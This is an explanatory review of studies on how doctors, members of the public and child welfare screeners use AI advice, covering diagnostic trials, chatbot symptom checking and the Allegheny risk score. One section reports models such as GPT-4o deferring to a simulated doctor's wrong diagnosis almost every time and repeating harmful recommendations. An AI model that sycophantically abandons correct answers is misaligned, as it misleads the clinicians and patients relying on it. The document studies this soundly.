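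Lack of training is another possible cause, since Goh and colleagues gave the doctors no instruction in writing prompts. Doctors who already used chatbots more than once a month seemed to gain more from GPT-4 than the others did, but the groups were too small to be sure. Some later studies of trained doctors found large gains. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, doctors who had taken a course in using AI scored 71.4% with a language model, against 42.6% in the comparison group. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, a before-and-after study of volunteers, also found higher scores when doctors used AI after a course. Neither study compared trained and untrained doctors using the same AI, so neither isolates the effect of the training. Sánchez also describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI were still misled by its mistakes.

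Doctors don't always need training to benefit from a chatbot. A second trial from Goh's group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors cases about treatment and testing decisions, with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). The doctors using it also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from extra thought.

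### Correct suggestions that doctors did not adopt

Doctors may also hold on to the first diagnosis they think of, a tendency called anchoring. Goh's trial can't test this because the doctors did not record their first diagnosis before consulting GPT-4.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) did collect those first opinions in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France. Doctors in the AI group made their own diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise their answers. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. The doctors didn't write the prompts, so poor prompting can't explain why those with AI scored about 20 points lower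 than GPT-5 alone.

In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Those 93 are much clearer failures of collaboration than anything in Goh's trial, because GPT-5 was right in each case, not just on average. Of 69 responses that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

The trial shows that doctors left correct advice unused, but it doesn't show why. Anchoring could explain this, but so could reasonable doubt, because GPT-5 was wrong in nearly a quarter of cases and the doctors didn't know which ones. A doctor who hadn't thought of a disease might also have known too little about it to recognise a good argument for it.

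The AI group's first answers were also surprisingly poor, with only 25.4% including the correct diagnosis, compared with 37.2% for the doctors who never saw the AI. The AI group had more trainees, so it may have been weaker. Its doctors may also have made less effort because they knew help was coming. If so, asking doctors for an opinion before showing them the AI's may capture their first thoughts rather than their best independent judgement.

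### Changing who answers first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve on the result of Goh's trial by changing how doctors and the AI interacted. Their Stanford-led trial used the same six cases and scoring scheme with 70 new doctors, and ran from December 2024 to January 2025. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions, and doctors only had to paste in the case.

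The 43 doctors in the AI-second group solved each case with ordinary resources, then gave the AI the case and their answers. The AI presented its own analysis, followed by a table comparing its diagnoses with the doctor's. The table showed where they agreed and included a critique of each diagnosis. The doctors could discuss it with the AI before keeping or changing their answers. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group saw the AI's analysis before answering and could ask for the comparison afterwards.

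| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| AI-second group, final answers | 82% |
| AI-first group, final answers | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups came much closer to the AI's score than the doctors in Goh's trial. But the 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, not a separate control group, so part of that group's improvement may have come from taking a second look. If the doctors held back at first because they expected help, that would also exaggerate the gain, although the doctors without AI in Goh's trial scored almost the same as this baseline.

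Everett and colleagues credit the redesign, since GPT-4 alone scored about as well in both trials. But no group in their trial used the ordinary chatbot, and the two trials differed in other ways. Their doctors had more experience with AI, and a member of the research team showed them how to paste in the cases. The AI also offered five diagnoses and seven next steps, but the doctors needed only three of each.

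The results give little support to the idea that an AI must know a doctor's reasoning to advise them well. Doctors in the AI-first group received the AI's advice without having shared their reasoning, and they did at least as well as the other group. They scored 3 points higher overall, but that difference could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6). They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16), but that analysis did not account for each doctor having answered several cases.

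If that lead is real, it has several possible explanations. Doctors who had not yet settled on a diagnosis may have considered the AI's suggestions more openly. They may also have anchored on the AI's answer instead of their own. Everett and colleagues say *Who Goes First?* (2022) found this anchoring effect among radiologists. With an AI this accurate, copying it more often would also raise scores.

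Evidence from other medical tasks doesn't show which order is best either. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which people did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the person or the AI handed the work to the other. This finding doesn't favour either group in Everett's trial, because both eventually had access to both views.

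### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

The order also affected what the AI produced. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. When they later checked 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the doctor's answers, and in 48% when it had.

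When the AI's answer matches a doctor's own, the doctor may take it as confirmation, even though the answer is partly based on the doctor's input. This resembles the radiologists' double-counting, except that here the workflow created the overlap.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models do the same. The researchers gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model diagnosed each case alone, with an expert's reasoning, and with misleading reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis. The researchers wrote the doctors' side themselves, so the study shows how the models responded but not what real doctors would have done next.

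Expert reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely on average to list the correct diagnosis. Much of that gain could come from the models repeating the expert's list, which already contained the correct diagnosis. Misleading reasoning made them 5.4 points less likely on average to list it, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o, from 2024, fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

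When a doctor's misleading reasoning leads a model to a wrong answer, the failure strictly counts as model error. But a hospital could avoid some of these errors with the same model by having it analyse the case before it sees the doctor's opinion.

A model that resists a doctor's mistakes may also resist the doctor's corrections. When the model had chosen a wrong diagnosis, Lopez and colleagues had the simulated doctor argue for the correct one. When the model had been right, the simulated doctor argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. An ideal model would always change its answer in the first situation and never in the second.

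| Model | Changed a wrong answer to the right one | Changed a right answer to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o agreed with the doctor almost regardless of who was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning usually kept its own answer, which protects a correct diagnosis but makes it harder for the doctor to correct a wrong one.

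Prompt wording can make a model less likely to be misled by a doctor's reasoning. Lopez and colleagues told three models that the doctor was inexperienced, uncertain, or both. Each wording recovered the correct diagnoses that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to misleading reasoning, and all three models still benefited from expert reasoning. The wordings were less reliable at stopping GPT-5 from repeating the doctor's most dangerous recommendations.

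These results favour recording the doctor's view early but keeping it from the AI until the AI has produced its own. The doctor can still pass on contextual information without revealing a preferred diagnosis. Comparing the two views afterwards would show real disagreements, and the doctor's first answer would record what they thought before seeing the AI's. Everett's system was meant to work this way, but it gave the model everything in one message and relied on an instruction to keep the two views separate. Running the AI's first analysis in a separate conversation would be more dependable.

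### From written cases to consultations

Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, including deciding what to ask the patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask, so the doctor did not have to write a query. The doctors' answers included a correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors could not use any other resources, and one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the assistant.

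The doctors saw these suggestions while still forming their own opinions, which may have made wrong ones harder to resist. When the assistant's top suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see it and in 38.8% where it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests a possible advantage of asking doctors to commit to their own judgment first, as the kidney specialists did, even if they then use less of the good advice.

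The effect on patients is less clear. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in which a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

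## Members of the public asking a chatbot about symptoms

Unlike doctors, most members of the public don't know which details of a case are likely to matter, and many ask a chatbot before they have spoken to a doctor. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

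Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people work out what might be wrong with them and where to seek care. Given the full description of a case, three language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models to assess the same cases named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than people who used whatever sources they normally would.

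### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that begin in everyday life, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each one until they all agreed on the best course of action. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out what mattered. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider, and a condition counted as relevant if any of them listed it.

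Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

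Each person worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, which gave 600 responses per group. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Their list of conditions counted as correct if at least one was relevant.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). About a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group's were. People with a chatbot did worse at this task than people without one, and much worse than the chatbot alone.

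The four groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right course of action. Overall, people chose it 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They tended to underestimate how serious the problem was, with or without a chatbot.

The people who used GPT-4o don't seem to have noticed that it wasn't helping. They were about as confident in their choices as the control group, and more willing to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

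### Where the right answers were lost

Bean and colleagues kept the conversations, so they could check whether a relevant condition had come up before the person answered.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

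Some of the loss happened before the model mentioned any relevant condition, and at least as much happened afterwards. With GPT-4o, the share fell by 29 percentage points between the first and second rows, and by more than 31 points between the second and third. With Command R+, the second fall was more than twice the first. So in every group, at least three in ten conversations contained a relevant condition but ended with an answer that named none.

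To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked, but the other nine never did.

Bean and colleagues report that one participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. All three details could have pointed to gallstones, and a doctor would have asked about them. The participant had them in the scenario but had no particular reason to think they mattered. Some people also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which can lead the model to discuss stress instead of looking for other causes.

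This is also a loss of contextual information, but it differs from the radiologists' and the doctors'. A doctor who has information the AI lacks can still use it when making the final decision. A member of the public may have the decisive fact but lack the medical knowledge to interpret it, so the fact can help only if they tell the model.

The first drop in the table may overstate this problem, though. The researchers asked the models directly for all the relevant conditions and counted a single match as a success. In conversation, people asked whatever they liked, and the models mentioned an average of only 2.21 conditions. A shorter list is less likely to include a match, even when the model has all the facts.

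### Choosing from a mixed list

Only 34.0% of the conditions that the models mentioned in conversation were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were relevant, which is only slightly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random.

Someone who sees meningitis and migraine in the same reply usually needs medical knowledge they don't have to choose between them. Two of the people whose conversations the researchers read seem to have judged the advice by its manner instead. One of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another person deliberately held back some symptoms and used them later to test the model's suggestions. This is a sensible check, but it also gives the model less information.

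People could sometimes recover when a conversation went wrong. In one conversation about renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant redirected it and reached the correct conclusion.

The scoring probably explains little of the loss at this stage. A computer program matched people's answers to the doctors' list, allowing for spelling mistakes and small differences in wording. When the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they found that the program had missed two correct ones and accepted two wrong ones. However, it may have overcounted the conditions the models suggested, because it searched only for names and would have included a condition that a model brought up and then dismissed.

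### How much of this was model error

The models were accurate on only one of the two questions, and only on average. Given the full scenario, they chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time (64.7% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for Command R+ and 48.8% for Llama 3). Llama 3 was wrong more often than right, and its lead over the people who used it was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the failure to choose the right care is therefore model error and shouldn't be cited as evidence that people fail to use good advice.

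The result for conditions is stronger evidence of a failure in the joint work, but it is also mixed. The doctors' list included every condition that any of four doctors thought worth considering, so when a model suggested something else, it was usually a possibility that none of them had raised. If all the model's suggestions had been relevant, people could have picked any of them and been right. Poor suggestions therefore caused part of the trouble people had in choosing, and a model that made fewer of them should reduce it.

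Some replies were wrong. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct answer and then added incorrect ones as the person gave more details. In two others, it focused on a term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, it recommended calling a partial US phone number and also the Australian emergency line, though all the participants were in the UK.

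In one example, two people with the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, both told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. That person got advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The missing word mattered because a sudden onset is an important sign of this kind of bleed. But the advice to lie down was wrong even for the incomplete description, since a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, another emergency. A fuller message would have prevented the mistake, and so would a better model, or one that asked how the headache had started.

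The researchers' own summaries give different causes for the failure. The paper's abstract identifies "user interactions" as the challenge, while the University of Oxford's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, begins with the models' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. Both descriptions fit the data, but they suggest different remedies.

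### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical chatbots with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios, all taken from MedQA, a widely used set of exam questions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

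An exam question leaves out both of the steps at which people lost the answer. Its author has already chosen the facts that matter and written them in medical language, and nobody has to read the model's reply and decide what to believe. The exam measures whether the model knows the medicine, which was seldom what held people back. (The comparison is rough for some scenarios. Only six questions mentioned tinnitus and ten mentioned the bleed on the brain, so chance alone would have blurred any relationship.)

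Simulated patients look more promising because they do have to hold a conversation. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They gave it each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times.

These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose the wrong one.

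The simulation was too optimistic, and it also hardly showed which cases would give people the most trouble. In cases where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing a course of action, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated.

The likely reason is that telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove the knowledge. It could name a relevant condition from these scenarios almost every time, so when it played the patient it probably mentioned the telling symptoms and recognised the right suggestion, both of which participants found hard.

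Research outside medicine has found other differences between simulated users and real ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for real users, and were about twice as likely to use polite phrases. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users often responded to an AI with agreement and validation, which real users almost never did. Real users also varied more from one conversation to the next. A chatbot tested on simulated users gets more cooperation than it will get from the public.

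### Pretend symptoms and old models

Bean's trial used written scenarios instead of ill participants to avoid putting anyone at risk, and the researchers accept that this leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Someone in pain knows where it hurts without rereading a page, and has a stronger reason to get the answer right than a participant earning £2.25. But real patients don't have a clear written description of their case to consult, and fear might make them worse at describing it.

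These differences could change the size of the gap between the people and the models, but they do less to explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, who were also pretending and earned the same fee.

A more serious objection is that the models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024 and are far behind current systems. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them would do any better. One of the researchers argues more firmly, in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that studies of newer versions in triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain.

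Some of the newer evidence, however, concerns errors by the model itself. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough. It sent patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. The researchers supplied the cases, so these errors did not come from members of the public leaving out symptoms or ignoring good advice. They show that recommending the right course of action was still a weak point in 2026.

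*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that, in the same test, the tool's recommendations in borderline cases shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. Real patients may well pass on such remarks.

The size of the model error is uncertain because the measurement depends on how researchers ask the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with exam-style prompts and with messages written as a patient might write them. The results changed with the format. A test that makes the model choose a letter from A to D may therefore be a poor measure of how it would answer a worried person, for the same reason that MedQA was.

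### Chatbots that ask questions first

If people don't know what to mention, the chatbot could ask. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026) tested this on people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app discussed their symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these covered the standard questions doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse, and two let the model decide what to ask.

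A list counted as correct if its top five diagnoses included the one the participant later reported getting from a healthcare provider. The interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average than the version that let the user lead. Whether they used the standard questions (77.5% correct) or chose their own (72.1%) made no detectable difference.

This is good evidence that the first loss in Bean's trial is avoidable. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the interviewing versions got easier cases, and the participants weren't acting. However, only 1,228 people reported a usable diagnosis. The researchers also excluded conversations with too little information for any medical assessment. People had communicated worst in those conversations, so the accuracy figures may be too high for the public at large.

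The study is less informative about the second loss because it scored the chatbot's list and didn't ask participants what they concluded from it. In Bean's study, participants named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time, while the models mentioned one about twice as often. Breda and colleagues nonetheless describe the 34.5% as the AI's accuracy when a layperson relays the facts, and attribute the fall from 94.9% largely to incomplete or misrepresented information. Asking better questions could bring the models' suggestions closer to what they achieve with the full scenario and still leave people unable to choose among them.

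People seem willing to answer a chatbot's clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and one trained to ask for context. Participants rated the version that asked for context as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. In interviews, other people said they valued the clarifying questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. The study measured satisfaction, not accuracy, and GPT-4o's users in Bean's trial were also satisfied.

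To help people choose what to do, chatbots probably need to answer differently. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. A long reply that combines self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions may be accurate but still leave the user unsure what to do now. A short question with a brief safety warning would serve them better. If they then report weakness on one side of the body, the chatbot should tell them to seek emergency care at once. If they had only skipped a meal and soon recovered, brief self-care advice might be enough.

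Another option is for a doctor to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients at a Boston clinic who talked to AMIE, a history-taking chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked questions, summarised the answers and invited the patient to correct the summary. It then gave the patient a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript. In 90% of cases, the list included the diagnosis that was in the patient's records eight weeks later.

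That figure may overstate AMIE's performance, because the doctors could read its list before making their own diagnoses. The trial also had no comparison group, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. A physician watched every conversation and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, said the study therefore can't show how safe the chatbot would be without that supervision, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. One patient became anxious when AMIE listed cancer as a possibility, and a doctor later rated that conversation "somewhat harmful".

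Few of the newer studies measure what people decide for themselves after using the tool, as Bean's did. One that comes closer looked at people's plans and the care they actually sought after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. It found that they were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately, according to Cheng (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*. A more direct comparison should come from *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a completed randomised trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in which members of the public assessed written cases with either a language model or an ordinary internet search.

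## Child welfare screeners using a risk score

Staff on the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have to decide whether to investigate a family now. They use a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates how likely a court is to remove the child from home within the next two years. Unlike the AI in the medical studies, the tool addresses a different question from the one its users have to answer.

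A score like this can be accurate only on average. If it works well, courts remove a much larger share of the children who score 20 than of those who score 5, but a score of 20 isn't wrong just because a particular child stays at home. Screeners would still have to decide which reports need an investigation even if the score forecast removals perfectly.

### Two different questions

A report usually begins when someone such as a teacher or relative calls. A call screener takes down the allegation, looks up records on the people involved, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, including sexual abuse, so the score matters only for the rest, most of which concern neglect.

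According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), the developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 past reports and 800 kinds of information. The information includes earlier reports about the family, criminal records and use of public mental health services. The tool turns its estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Until late 2018, it also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and screeners saw whichever score was higher. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

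Some scores also set a default decision. Under the 2024 rules, a score of 18 or more set the default to "investigate" if the household included a child under 16. A score of 12 or less set it to "do not investigate" if every child was at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults. The caseworkers who investigate never see the score, so it can't directly sway them towards removing a child.

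The county's website still described the tool as in use in October 2026, but the county's descriptions of the score have varied. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Another version of the page describes it as a prediction of "future involvement in child welfare". Neither outcome is quite the same as removal by a court.

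In July 2021, researchers observed and interviewed nine hotline screeners and four supervisors, and reported their findings in two papers. In one, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), staff explained that some children enter foster care because of conflict with their parents rather than abuse, and that removal is wrong for many families with real safety problems. One staff member also pointed out that the county's involvement itself raises the risk of removal, since only the county can remove a child.

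Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) addresses a similar objection, that the tool merely predicts the child welfare system's own decisions. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which children with higher scores also had higher rates of hospital treatment for injuries, which is some evidence that the tool does more than that. Removal is therefore a reasonable sign of danger, but an indirect and slow one. Screeners ask about needs that can't wait two years, such as whether there is food in the fridge.

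### When the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the tool's launch, a fault caused some of the family's records to reach it as zeros, so screeners saw incorrect scores, though the errors were usually small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with staff's decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

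Staff did pay attention to the tool. They sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after they began using it, but they chose different ones. Of the reports whose correct score was high enough to set the default to "investigate", they sent 58% for investigation before the tool and 71% afterwards.

Staff also noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. Caseworkers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second.

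Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the range. When the default was set to "investigate", they investigated 66% of reports overall and 57% of those where the fault had wrongly set that default.

The faulty scores were model errors, so they are not an example of collaboration failing despite accurate outputs. They matter here because staff had good reasons for many of their departures from the score. However, staff could still see in the county's database the records that the tool had received as zeros. The study doesn't show that staff could improve on a correctly calculated score, which is harder than making up for missing data.

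De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these screeners learned the job without the tool and ask whether newer staff would do as well. By the 2021 visits, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without it.

### What screeners know about a family

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), the other paper from those visits, describes how staff decide when to depart from the score. They often have information that the tool lacks. A family's score may be high because separated parents keep reporting each other during a custody dispute. In one case, the score seemed to be high because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a visiting relative, and the tool had no record of the visit. Since 2018 the tool has taken the allegation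 into account, but only as a broad category such as "neglect".

Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report with a risk score of 20, the maximum. The screener saw no point in investigating the home because the child was already locked up. Even if the score was a fair estimate of that child's risk of removal, the screener may have been right that an investigation was pointless.

Screeners, like the radiologists who had patient histories, can act on facts the AI never receives, whereas the people who left out symptoms when they consulted a chatbot could not.

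Knowing more about a family doesn't guarantee a better decision, though. To discourage staff from manipulating the tool, the county told them little about how it works, so they had to guess. Many believed that a report with more people in it always scores higher. More parents or alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but more children lower it, so a screener who discounts a high score because the family has many children is making a mistake.

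Caseworkers can also use missing context as an excuse to dismiss a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with it, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on the family's history and lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues describe this as rationalising. The explanation may often be correct, but a caseworker can give it for any score they dislike.

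### Pressure not to override

Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default to investigate. They didn't know of any fixed limit on overrides, but felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. They also had to write down their reasons for each override, which they found tedious. When they used this process to question a score, they tended to get an explanation of why the score was right.

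Some staff admitted that they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers then watched them switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score wasn't high enough to make an investigation the default.

If a screener follows the score because they are being watched, and their own judgement was better, they are over-relying on the AI, but not because they trust it too much. Teaching staff about the tool's weaknesses would not remove the pressure. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, being watched made people use good advice less, but in Allegheny County it seems to have made screeners follow the score more.

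Despite the pressure, staff overrode between a fifth and a third of the tool's defaults to investigate in its first two years, depending on how researchers counted. Kawakami and colleagues did not follow what happened to the families, so the interviews do not show whether decisions made under pressure were worse.

Allegheny County DHS acknowledges that some screeners felt pressured, and says they trusted the tool less because they knew little about it. But it argues that unaided judgement had serious problems. Before the tool, screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk reports for investigation and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Those figures use the tool's definition of risk, so they can't show which question screeners should be answering, but they do suggest that staff had not been using families' records consistently.

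### The dispute over racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule to investigate every child who scored 15 or more. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71.0% of Black children and 51.0% of white children. Staff using the tool investigated 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children.

In April 2022, the county told the researchers that its analysts had used different data and excluded different reports. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with the county's data and exclusions.

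| Who decides | Gap between Black and white children's investigation rates, original data | Same gap, county's data |
|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 20.0 points | 17.9 points |

The main finding held up, but the comparison between the rule and staff using the tool reversed. The rule was more accurate than staff in the original data (51.0% against 46.5%) but slightly less accurate in the county's data (48.4% against 50.4%). The researchers no longer think their figures show which is better.

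The measure also favours the tool. It counts a decision to investigate as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. Cheng and colleagues compare this to scoring staff on "a game that they are not playing", because staff were not trying to predict either event.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison with the tool alone is "purely theoretical", because nobody designed the tool to work without people. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that developed it. The three researchers instead compare decisions before and after the tool arrived, using reports from 2010 to 2020. They estimate that the tool reduced the gap in investigation rates by 3.3 points, from about 11, and the gap in removals by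 about 1.7 points, or roughly half. To check the removal estimate, they used reports that the county had to investigate by law, which the tool could not have affected.

These findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues show that staff using the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool would have alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues show that they produced a smaller gap than staff had without it. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the tool. In the county's revised data, the gap was only 0.7 points smaller after the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant effect on disparities in either direction. The study by Rittenhouse and colleagues has the advantage of covering a much longer period.

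They also found that the improvement was mostly in high-risk reports, where the tool usually sets the default to "investigate". The default that staff resented may therefore have helped them treat Black and white families more alike.

A smaller gap is not necessarily better, since staff could narrow it by overlooking children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that missed cases and unnecessary investigations fell for both Black and white children. But they identify these errors by whether the child was later removed from home, which is again what the tool predicts.

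### When departing from the score is a mistake

A screener can disagree with an accurate score without under-relying on it. The screener may have information the tool lacks, as with the child who was already locked up, or a different goal, such as protecting children from immediate danger.

Having a different goal is harder to defend, because the county deliberately chose a long-term prediction to get staff to look beyond the latest allegation. In a 2018 interview that Kawakami and colleagues quote, a deputy director said that screeners focused on the allegation and not on "the child's future risk a year or two down the line". If a child is neglected for years, no single report may look urgent, and a screener who considers only immediate safety could dismiss every one, which would be under-reliance by the county's standard.

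Some staff were willing to consider long-term risk but were confused about how to weigh it against immediate safety. A more accurate score would not help them weigh the two. The tool is a conventional predictive model that works from database records. A newer AI that could read the screener's notes might pick up more context, but it would still predict the wrong outcome if the county trained it to predict removals.

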